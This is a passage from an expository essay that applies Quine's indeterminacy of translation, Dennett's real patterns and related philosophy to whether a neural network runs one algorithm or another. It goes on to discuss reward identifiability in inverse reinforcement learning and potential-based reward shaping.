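A simpler kind of ambiguity doesn't need an elaborate map. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs, in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts).

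| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is "true" | If low is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high voltages mean "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If low voltages mean "true", it computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. Fresco and colleagues argue that nothing about the gate favours either labelling, so it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) uses the no-fact reading to define such cases as ones in which a fixed physical system could be computing several functions and there is no fact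 about which it actually computes.

This ambiguity is much narrower than Putnam's. We can measure the voltages, and the labels must apply consistently to inputs and outputs, so nobody can turn the gate into XOR by relabelling it. Some functions are not ambiguous at all. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the table for NOT gives NOT again, and a majority vote among three inputs also stays the same. Such functions are rare. Only four of the 16 possible functions of two inputs stay the same under this swap, and each of those just repeats or reverses one input. With five inputs, the proportion is one in 65,536.

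People who call this gate AND and people who call it OR also agree about every voltage, and swapping the labels turns one description into the other, so for this gate the difference looks like one of notation. Swapping labels isn't enough in Oron Shagrir's variant, which Fresco and colleagues adapt. That device has three voltage ranges, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It computes OR if we count both medium and high as "true", and AND if we count only high as "true".

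No rule converts one of these labellings into the other, because "true" in the OR labelling could mean either medium or high. But each labelling only leaves out a distinction that the other keeps, and the three-level table contains both distinctions. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that discussions of this subject have conflated two separate problems, one of which concerns how we group a system's physical states and match them to abstract ones.

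A device's surroundings can sometimes give a reason to prefer one description of it over another. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box that receives 2 and 3 and outputs 5. It seems to be adding, but if the numbers are base-10 logarithms, it has multiplied 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. They think the same question arises for a neurone that helps locusts escape approaching objects. To answer it, a scientist would have to look beyond the neurone's inputs and outputs, for example at the structures next to it. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also give them good reason to choose between computational ones.

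A language model's inputs and outputs are words, so they already have labels, and Sutter and colleagues also hold these labels fixed. Labels inside the model can still be ambiguous, because a researcher has to decide whether a high activation means "true" or "false". Restricting alignment maps doesn't remove this ambiguity, since even an identity map leaves that decision open. But the ambiguity is a much smaller problem than an unrestricted map, which can supply whole steps of an algorithm.

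### Restricting the map

The usual way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The construction in the proof then fails, because a rotation can't send every mixed case to a separately chosen point. But linear maps can still connect unrelated parts of a network, as parasite features show. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too can learn some of the task.

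Researchers choose to use linear maps, but once they have, whether one of them fits is a fact about the network. Some evidence supports this choice. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can easily use information that a linear map can find. Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that encodes a variable of an algorithm non-linearly.

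Some smaller networks are known to store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite networks trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of an activation pattern stores a symbol and the pattern's size stores the symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss this information even though the network uses it.

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity, so that a simple map can beat a complicated one that scores slightly higher. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to find information in a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, and others weighed its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never resolved this debate.

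A complexity penalty draws on facts about the network. In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became good enough as training went on, so the search could detect a change in the model itself. But no measurement determines how much extra accuracy should justify adding a layer to the map. Two researchers who set different penalties could choose different explanations from identical results.

The same problem affects the choice of algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake would fit the network perfectly. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. The reason for choosing the simple algorithm would then be a fact about the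 system rather than a general preference for simplicity.

Testing a map on new inputs provides better evidence. In the main experiments on language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with completely different names for training and testing. On the untrained model, even complex maps failed. On the trained model, non-linear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fitted fairly well.

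This difference does reflect a fact about the network, because only the model's weights differed between the two cases. A likely reason is that an untrained model represents each name by random numbers, so what a map learns about "Mary" doesn't help it with a name it wasn't trained on. A trained model handles new names much like familiar ones, so what the map learns about one name can apply to others.

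Researchers still have to decide which inputs count as new. The maps that scored over 80% on untrained matching networks were tested on inputs outside their training data, but the same random process produced both sets. A failed search also doesn't prove that no map would generalise. Sutter and colleagues found no good map for a version of the Pythia model trained from a different random start, and they suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. Finding a map that generalises doesn't show that only one algorithm fits, either. They tried just one algorithm on the sentence task, and another might have generalised equally well.

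Geiger and colleagues centre their response to the theorem on generalisation. They accept that, if any reversible map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers. They still see some value in the idea of implementation, because each map lets a researcher control the network and predict the result, though it may not provide a good explanation.

One example is a circuit for the matching task that has two parts. One part checks whether the first pair matches, and the other works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair on its own, but comparing the two results reveals whether it matches. A reversible map can therefore turn this circuit into one that checks each pair and compares the verdicts. To change the first verdict to "mismatch", a researcher would have to fix the output of one part and also rewrite the rule that the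 other part follows. This gives the researcher perfect control, but many people would deny that the circuit really checks the pairs separately.

Geiger and colleagues think this reluctance comes from what we expect of explanations. We usually want to know what a system will do in situations we haven't tested, or after further training. If a child solves the matching task by checking each pair and comparing the verdicts, we can expect her to succeed when one of the pairs is made up of arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. We can expect this only if the algorithm describes how she really handles new objects. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that supports this approach. The study used only linear maps to locate variables inside language models and predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task.

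Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another. The choice of map therefore depends partly on what a researcher wants to predict, but whether the predictions come true depends on the network. This is a good reason to reject a map that merely memorises answers, but it doesn't help to choose between two maps that lead to incompatible algorithms if both algorithms predict the network's behaviour equally well on every new input and after any further training. Geiger and colleagues would count both algorithms as implemented, and would have no reason, from prediction alone, to call either one the real algorithm.

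## If no test separates two explanations, is there a fact about which is right?

Two algorithms could in principle predict everything a network does, on every input and under every intervention, and still look like different algorithms. No test could then separate them, but researchers could still ask which one the network actually runs. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1960, when W. V. Quine described two translators who write conflicting dictionaries of the same language. Both dictionaries work perfectly, and Quine claimed that no fact determines which is correct.

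### Agreeing on the evidence and agreeing on the facts

In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore explains Quine's position by separating three ways accounts can agree. Accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence. They are physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of the basic states that physics describes, whether or not anyone could detect those arrangements. The third way is for them to be the same account.

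Two descriptions can be empirically equivalent without being physically equivalent. Moore imagines a universe in which things grow as they move away from the centre of the earth, while the geometry of space differs in just the way needed to hide the change. No measurement could distinguish this universe from the one we think we live in. But the two descriptions disagree about what is going on, so Quine held that only one of them is true. The choice between them is underdetermined, meaning that there is a fact about which is true but the evidence doesn't settle it.

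If two physically equivalent accounts contradict each other, even a complete list of the physical facts would not favour either one. Quine called the choice between such accounts indeterminate.

Most ties between explanations of real networks have been less severe than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient underdetermination, where the evidence we have doesn't settle the choice, from permanent underdetermination, where no possible evidence could. The choice between the Clock and Pizza explanations was transiently underdetermined until researchers measured more than the networks' answers.

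| What the rivals agree on | What they disagree about | What this would mean for a network |
|---|---|---|
| the evidence so far | the results of tests nobody has run | the epistemic reading |
| all possible evidence | the physical facts | one explanation is right, but nobody could find out which |
| all the physical facts | some further claim | the no-fact reading |
| every claim they make | only the symbols | the notational reading |

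### Why Quine thought translation was different

Quine imagines a translator who meets people whose language nobody else has studied. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The translator tries the word on other occasions, and the speaker agrees to it when a rabbit is present and rejects it when an owl is, so "rabbit" seems to be the right translation. A second translator, who suspects that these people think in terms of parts, writes down "undetached rabbit part". The same observations support this translation, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

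The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to rule out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", since an ear is not a foot. Quine replied that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether a translator can always defend a strange translation by reinterpreting other phrases in this way.

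This shows only that the evidence leaves the choice open. Noam Chomsky objected that the same is true of every science, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently. Physical theories also go beyond the evidence, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees.

Quine answered that Chomsky had missed a second gap. Once we settle on a theory of the physical world, we treat its facts as fixed, and they fix other facts. The average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, for example, fixes its temperature. But Quine thought that both dictionaries would fit even if we knew every physical fact. Since he also held that all facts depend on physical ones, he concluded that there was no fact about which dictionary was correct.

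Chomsky's supporters can reply that linguists study the facts Quine says are missing. According to *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, Quine's side answers that linguistics itself relies on the notion of meaning, which Quine's argument calls into question. Neither reply is likely to persuade the other side, because the two sides disagree about which facts exist, not about what speakers do.

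According to George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, Quine's position assumes that no hidden relation, like the one between a father and a child, links a word to an object. If there were such a relation, there would be a fact about which link held, and Chomsky would be right that translation is only underdetermined. Quine thought that to say a foreign word refers to rabbits is just to choose a dictionary that pairs it with "rabbit". George remarks that Quine assumes this view more than he defends it. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who already doubts that there is a hidden relation.

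Quine thought it was easy to show that the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts is indeterminate, because one can change what a word refers to and adjust the rest of the sentence to compensate. He also claimed that whole sentences could have translations with different overall meanings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that he later called this a conjecture. A good translation must preserve connections among sentences, such as which ones a speaker will accept after accepting another, and it isn't obvious that two very different translations could both do so. Explanations of networks face a similar requirement when researchers test their intermediate steps as well as their outputs.

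### What would make it a matter of no fact?

Taylor (2013), in *Essays on indeterminacy*, describes indeterminacy in general as underdetermination by more basic facts. On Quine's official definition, no fact decides between two accounts if they are physically equivalent. Taylor objects that Quine's arguments can't establish anything this strong. Physically equivalent dictionaries would have to succeed or fail together however people behaved. Quine's rabbit example shows only that both dictionaries fit the speakers' actual behavior. If the speakers had used their words differently, one dictionary might have worked and the other failed.

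Taylor also finds a tension between the definition and Quine's belief that all facts depend on physical ones. If "no fact" means "no physical difference", this belief is true by definition, so it gives no independent reason to reject the view that facts about meaning exist in their own right.

Both standards make sense for networks. A researcher could ask whether two explanations fit every intervention on one network (the weaker standard), or whether they would also fit exactly the same networks if the weights were different (the stronger one). The weaker standard is enough when the question is which explanation is right about this network. The stronger one is useful because explanations that meet it make the same claims about every network they could describe.

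The counting and relocated explanations of the hand-built XOR network meet the stronger standard. Both place AND in h2, but the counting explanation places the number of ones in h1, while the relocated explanation places OR in h1 − h2. Since the number of ones always equals OR plus AND and the output formulas are equivalent, any network that fits one explanation also fits the other.

### From languages to a network

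Quine's translator could observe only behaviour, but researchers can see everything inside a network. They can also recover the weights by experiment. The second unit of the XOR network computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If a researcher sets x1 to 2 and x2 to 0, the unit's value is 1. Raising x1 to 3 raises the value to 2, so the weight on x1 must be 1. The researcher can find the weight on x2 and the bias by trying other inputs.

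This works only if the researcher can read the units as well as the output. Doubling every number that feeds into h1 and halving the weight that carries h1 to the output would leave every answer unchanged, but a researcher who read h1 would see that its value had doubled.

Suppose the physical facts about a network consist of its weights, its layout and its responses to every setting of its parts. Each of these facts shows up in the result of some intervention. If two explanations correctly predict every such result, both are compatible with all the physical facts. Our inability to tell which is right then isn't due to ignorance, because no hidden physical fact could make one of them wrong. Either the explanations mean the same thing, or they differ about something the physical facts don't determine.

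This conclusion applies only to explanations that make a prediction about every one of these interventions.

Quine would probably have accepted that a network's internal states matter. On his view, most statements about what someone believes are true or false because of the state of that person's nerves. He made an exception for beliefs such as the belief in the essential nobility of humanity, where there may be nothing in the nerves or in any possible behaviour that distinguishes real belief from lip service. So whether there is a fact about what someone believes depends on the case, and the same could be true of which algorithm a network uses.

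### Facts that might lie outside the weights

Someone who thinks there is still a fact about which explanation is right needs to say where that fact comes from. Moore suggests asking people who deny that there are facts about what words refer to whether they have considered the speaker's brain or the causal links between words and objects, and whether there could be physical facts of a kind nobody has thought of yet.

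Some further facts about networks exist but seem irrelevant to which explanation is right. The same weights can run on different chips, which heat up differently and store the numbers in different places, but the network still computes the same function through the same sequence of activations. We would not normally say that moving it to another chip changed its algorithm.

Training history is a better candidate. Suppose a company trains a network to sort photographs of cats and dogs, and an artist types exactly the same weights into another machine by chance. We could reasonably say that the first network has a purpose the second lacks. But the two networks respond identically to every input, intervention and change to their weights. If only the first runs the sorting algorithm, then which algorithm a network runs depends on more than how it works now. That would be strange for an algorithm,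 though not for a purpose. In Marr's terms, training history seems more relevant to the computational level than to the algorithmic one.

Training history can also fail to settle which explanation is right. A full record of training would list the examples, the errors and every change to the weights. In the XOR network, each change to h1 and h2 has the same effect whether we describe it in terms of the count or in terms of OR, so the record would fit both explanations.

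A network's surroundings can supply facts too. They can show, for instance, whether a box that turns 2 and 3 into 5 is adding numbers or multiplying quantities that those numbers stand for. This helps when two explanations disagree about what the inputs and outputs represent, but not when they differ only in the variables they place between the inputs and outputs.

David Lewis proposed a different kind of fact. On his view, the world, not our language, makes some properties more natural than others. He used Nelson Goodman's puzzle, in which "grue" applies to green things until a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Everything a speaker has called "green" so far has also been grue, so nothing the speaker has done shows which property "green" picks out. Lewis held that it picks out green because green things really are alike in a way that grue things aren't. He would likewise have chosen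 rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, although he had earlier accepted that a language could have a good grammar of either kind.

The same idea could apply to networks. A single unit might be a more natural place to locate a variable than a difference between two units, and both would be more natural than a map that scrambles a whole layer's activations. The counting explanation of the XOR network would then be right and the relocated one wrong, even though no intervention separates them.

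This position is coherent, and it would support the common suspicion that a complicated map has not found the real algorithm. But its defenders have to say what makes a part of a network natural. Single units are an obvious choice in the hand-built network, because its designer gave each unit a role. In the trained matching network, the two verdicts appeared only after a rotation. If the natural parts are the ones that support good predictions or have simple effects, then we can test for them, but two explanations that agree on every test may still use equally natural parts. If naturalness is a further fact that no test reveals, the explanations are permanently underdetermined, and nobody could learn which is right.

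### When two theories are one

Alternatively, the explanations may only seem to disagree. In a trivial example from Quine, spelling one of a theory's technical terms differently throughout produces a different set of sentences, but nobody would call it a rival theory. The same is true of classical physics written in English and in German.

Moore considers people who accept all the same scientific sentences as us, except that they swap the words "molecule" and "electron". Many of their sentences seem to contradict ours. We would still conclude that they use two words differently, not that they are wrong about chemistry. The apparent contradictions disappear when we translate their "molecule" as our "electron" and vice versa.

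Donald Davidson thought that some of Quine's rival translations were like this. One interpreter says that "Rome" refers to Rome and that "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. Another says that "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and that "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy. The two changes cancel out, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both interpretations. Davidson compared choosing between them to choosing between temperature scales, and didn't think it showed that there were no facts about meaning.

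The comparison works only if we mention the scale. "It is 20 degrees" and "it is 68 degrees" contradict each other unless we add "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit". Similarly, the interpreters contradict each other if they mean the same thing by "refers", but not if each says only what "Rome" refers to under a particular scheme of interpretation.

Another of Davidson's examples fits the comparison less easily. Someone calls emeralds blue. We could say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. As with the two numbers that add up to 10, a change in what we take her to mean makes up for a change in what we take her to believe. But her sentence "that emerald is blue" is true on the first interpretation and false on the second. Anyone who thinks she must simply be right or wrong will feel that making truth relative to an interpretation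 leaves something out.

Physics contains a similar dispute. Newton's laws predict the same collisions and orbits if we add 5 metres per second, in the same direction, to the velocity of everything in the universe. We can translate every claim in one description into the other by adding or subtracting that velocity. Newton believed in absolute space, so he thought there was a fact about how fast a body was really moving. On that view, the two descriptions contradict each other, and nobody could ever find out which is true. If we give up absolute velocity and keep only velocities relative to other things, the disagreement disappears. The best reason to give it up is that it makes no difference to any prediction. Being able to translate between the descriptions doesn't settle whether we should.

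Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a harder case. For a weight on a spring, the Lagrangian formulation uses position and velocity, while the Hamiltonian one uses position and momentum. Momentum here is mass times velocity, so converting between the two is simple. In some other systems, different velocities give the same momentum, and this simple conversion fails. The philosopher Jill North has argued that Hamiltonian mechanics needs less geometrical structure, and that the two formulations therefore make different claims about the world. Her opponents dispute which parts of the mathematics are claims about the world.

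Clark Glymour proposed a formal standard for such cases in 1970. Roughly, two theories are equivalent if each can define the other's terms so that, with the definitions added, both have exactly the same consequences. This requires translations in both directions, and translating a claim and then translating it back must give something equivalent to the original. Hans Halvorson and Thomas Barrett later studied a looser standard that also lets a theory define new kinds of object. A geometry that mentions only points can then be equivalent to one that mentions only lines, because a line can be defined by a pair of points and a point by a pair of crossing lines.

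### A test for a difference of notation

These ideas suggest a practical test for two explanations of a network:

1. Describe what each explanation claims about the inputs, units, weights and outputs, which both sides can identify in the same way.
2. Write a dictionary that defines the variables of each explanation in terms of the other's.
3. Translate every claim, including claims about interventions, into the other explanation and back again.
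4. Check whether any disagreement remains.

The counting and relocated explanations show why the third step must include interventions. Their predictions about switching on AND in a run on 1,0 differ only because different variables are held fixed. The counting explanation predicts −1 with the count held at 1, while the relocated explanation predicts 0 with OR held at 1. OR is the count minus AND, so switching on AND with the count held at 1 lowers OR to 0. The relocated explanation then also predicts 0 − 1 = −1.

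| Explanations | Dictionary | Does it work both ways? | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in ones and count in half-units | double or halve the count | yes | nothing |
| Counting and relocated | OR = count − AND | yes | at most, which variable is the natural one |
| Counting and the original logic explanation | OR is true if the count is at least 1 | no, because "true" could mean 1 or 2 | whether the count matters, which the raw output shows |
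| "Not P" and "Q and not P" | none that keeps P, Q and the output the same | no | the answer when P and Q are both false |

The dictionary also has to be more than a list of answers. When an unrestricted alignment map makes two XOR algorithms fit one network, a researcher could list which state of one algorithm goes with which state of the other. For a network with infinitely many inputs, the list would never end, and its entries would depend on the results that the explanations are supposed to predict. A definition like "OR is the count minus AND" applies to every case before anyone knows the result. Telling a very long definition from a list still takes some judgement, because there is no sharp line between them.

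One can also remove too much. Moore describes a manoeuvre, which Quine credited to Davidson, of rescuing a false theory by giving its terms new meanings. The new theory may be true, but the old one, as its supporters understood it, is still false. Similarly, one could make "Q and not P" agree with "not P" by deciding that P and Q no longer refer to those units. That would change the subject instead of settling the dispute, so the test begins with terms that both sides identify in the same way.

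The notational reading is correct when nothing remains in dispute, and the epistemic reading applies when the dispute is about the result of some intervention. The no-fact reading applies only to the remaining disputes, in which both sides accept every result and every translation but each insists that its own variable is the one the network really uses.

Moore's argument against Quine suggests that even these disputes may not be as deep as they look. Suppose we have chosen one of two accounts and no fact favours either. Then we can't say that people who chose the other are mistaken. Moore concludes that we have to say they mean something different by some of their words. This is awkward for Quine, who rejected any sharp line between sentences that are true because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of the facts. Someone who doesn't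 share his doubts about meaning has a reason to look for the words that the two sides use differently.

Researchers who disagree about networks often mean different things by "runs" or "implements". One may say that a network runs an algorithm only if single units carry its variables, while another allows any simple combination of units. Both can be right by their own standards, just as two people can use different cut-offs for baldness. But readers who are told only that "this network runs the algorithm" may be unable to work out whether it does so by another researcher's standard. They can work this out from the weights and the mapping from variables to units.

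### Two patterns in the same data

The test assumes that each explanation is meant to be exactly right. Explanations of large networks are rarely exactly right, and Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that two imperfect explanations can both describe something real.

Dennett begins with a picture of 900 dots in rows of ninety, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the picture looks like a row of black bars. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. The rule "ten black, ten white, repeat" is much shorter. If nine of the dots are wrong, we can add a list of exceptions at about ten bits each, for roughly 90 bits plus the rule. If a quarter are wrong, even an efficient list takes about 730 bits, so the description is only slightly shorter than the dot-by-dot list. If half are wrong at random, it is no shorter. Dennett says that a pattern is real if it can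 be used to describe the data in fewer bits than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Dennett argues that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In his example, Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of what Jones regards as noise. Both get rich by betting on what comes next. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones does less work and can place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no basis for calling one right and the other wrong.

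This differs slightly from the no-fact reading, because the two rules make different predictions about particular dots. If one algorithm correctly predicts the results of 90% of the interventions on a network and another predicts 97%, they must disagree on some interventions. Both explanations are true if we present them as right 90% and 97% of the time. They conflict only if we present both as exact, and then both are false.

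Dennett's other main example resembles a neural network more closely, because nothing in it is hidden. In the Game of Life, each square on a grid is on or off. A square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is at the next step, a square with exactly three will be on, and every other square will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole future of the grid. People also soon notice shapes such as gliders, groups of five squares that seem to crawl across the grid. Dennett asks whether gliders really move, or whether squares just turn on and off. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these shapes, perhaps using trillions of squares. An observer who recognised it could predict its next move by thinking about chess, without calculating what each square would do.

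Dennett thinks both descriptions are about something real, and that the higher-level one is worth using because it saves an enormous amount of work. He doesn't require the order in a system's behaviour to come from a matching set of rules inside it. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, though those principles aren't written anywhere in the bird. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought beliefs were real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also appeared, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Researchers who test an algorithm's intermediate steps are looking for roughly what Fodor wanted, and a network can fail their tests but still contain a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

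When two interpretations of a system's beliefs and desires predict its behaviour equally well, Dennett denies that there must be a fact about which is true. He holds that the pattern in the behaviour is real, but that there is no deeper fact for the interpretations to get right or wrong.

McAllister (2026) objects in *Is any pattern nonreal?* that no standard can separate real patterns from the endless others we can find in data, and that if any are real, all must be. For networks, this would bring back the problem that any algorithm fits them.

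Dennett's measure gives a partial answer. He considers someone who calls each picture by a single letter. This doesn't shorten the description, because the system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and those names would be as long as the pictures. An alignment map that stores a separate answer for every case has a similar problem. The algorithm looks short only because we haven't counted the length of the map, and if we count both, most such maps save nothing. The measure therefore rules out the extreme cases, but it leaves many patterns that save a little, and it doesn't settle how much a pattern has to save before we should take it seriously.

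### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists regularly choose between theories on grounds other than fit with the evidence. Quine listed simplicity, familiarity, breadth, the ability to suggest new ideas, and changing as few existing beliefs as possible. He regarded these virtues as practical. They are a natural way to choose between two explanations of a network that no test separates, but it is less clear that they are evidence of truth.

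Preferences among explanations, such as the preference for keeping existing beliefs, can be evidence when further tests are possible. In the nineteenth century, Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took a new theory, Einstein's general relativity. We know that keeping the existing theory was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury because people later found out what was there.

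If simple explanations of networks usually go on to predict new interventions better than complicated ones, researchers have a good reason to trust a simple explanation that they have only partly tested. That record cannot support a choice between explanations that agree on every intervention, because neither could ever turn out to predict better. Probability theory makes the same point. For two explanations A and B and any results D:

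P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

If A and B predict all results equally well, the last fraction is always 1, so the explanations keep the relative probabilities they started with, however many experiments researchers run. Someone who initially thought the simpler one twice as likely will still think so at the end, and no result can show whether that initial judgment was reasonable.

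Simplicity also depends on the language we measure it in. To us, "grue" is complicated because its definition needs a date. A community that grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for things that are blue until the date and green afterwards, would find "green" complicated, since they would have to define it as "grue until the date and bleen afterwards". In the XOR network, the counting explanation has the simpler mapping, because one unit carries the count, while the relocated explanation has the simpler output formula, OR minus AND. Someone who believes in natural properties can say that one of these languages matches the world better. Without that belief, it is hard to see why the simpler description in our own language should be more likely to be true.

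A researcher can still have good practical reasons for choosing one. The counting explanation makes it easier to change a single unit and predict the effect, while the relocated one may be easier to compare with a network that has separate units for OR and AND. The researcher then needs to state the choice and keep to it throughout an argument. Moore points out that it is true that electrons have negative charge and positrons have positive charge, although no fact determined which charge should be called negative.

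## Which candidate goals can new situations tell apart?

Two goals, like two algorithms, can produce the same behaviour in every situation tested so far. Goals add a further difficulty, because researchers can't copy a goal from one run of a network into another until they have found where the network stores it, if it stores it anywhere. Most work has instead put the system in new situations and watched what it does.

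### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to act so as to maximise the total. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the agent's behaviour to infer a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could watch a control system run and recover the function that it minimises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started from a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the environment, and characterised all the reward functions that would make it the best policy.

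An agent's observed behavior is always consistent with many candidate goals. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that can be removed by observing the agent in more environments from ambiguity that would remain however many environments were used.

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Doubling every state's reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policies are best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same best policies as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They prove that when rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions lead to the same best policies in every environment if and only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other.

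They also include the case of an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does is optimal, and no series of observations can contradict the claim that it wants nothing. "Wants nothing" and "wants to reach the exit" are different claims, not the same claim in different units. Observations can still count against the first claim. If an indifferent agent picks one of four directions at random, the chance that it makes ten particular moves in a row is about one in a million, while an agent that wants to reach the exit might make them every time. Someone could reply that the indifferent agent happens to have a habit of walking to the exit, but then the habit explains the behaviour, not the reward.

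The remaining ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent on a grid takes a shortest route to square x from wherever it starts, and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest route to x allows it. The experimenter moves the walls to find out. One new maze shows that the agent values y. In another, where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, the agent goes to y.

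The second maze also gives a rough measure of how much y is worth relative to x, and further mazes can narrow the range. Suppose the agent counts a reward 80% as much for each step it has to wait, and collects the reward on every step it spends on a square. It chose y, which it could reach seven steps sooner than x, so y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x. If the agent still chose x when x was ten steps away, six steps farther than y, then y could be worth at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%, as much as x.

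An experimenter with complete control over the environment can make the range of possible rewards for a state as narrow as desired. The method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best, the next gamble can offer 75%, and so on. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices determine the state's reward to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best rewards. A single environment can test all the states at once.

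Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5 points, even with the best method they tried. Adding mazes chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible worked much better.

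### A change that no new layout reveals

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If a reward can also depend on the move from one state to the next, there is another way to change it without changing the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found it while studying reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. They assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each move:

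R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for moving from s to s′, and γ is the discount rate, which multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. The potential must be zero in any state where a run ends.

Suppose γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. An agent at A can reach the end through B, with rewards of 1 and then 0, or through C, with rewards of 0 and then 2. Let the potential of B be 3 and every other potential be 0.

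| Move | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| B to the end | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Total through B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C to the end | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total through C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent goes through C under either reward function because both totals are the same as before, even though the two functions look like different preferences. Under the new one, the agent seems to like arriving at B and dislike leaving it.

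This doesn't depend on the map. For a route that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the added terms are:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent enters it and subtracted when the agent leaves. This leaves the potential of the last state, which is zero, minus the potential of the first, which is the same for every route from that starting point. For example, if someone opens a passage from B to C that has an original reward of 0, the route through both earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 under the original reward and 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 under the new one. Loops make no difference either, because each time the agent leaves B it loses what it gained by arriving. With a discount rate γ below 1, entering a state adds γ times its potential, and the next move, which counts γ times as much, subtracts the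 same amount.

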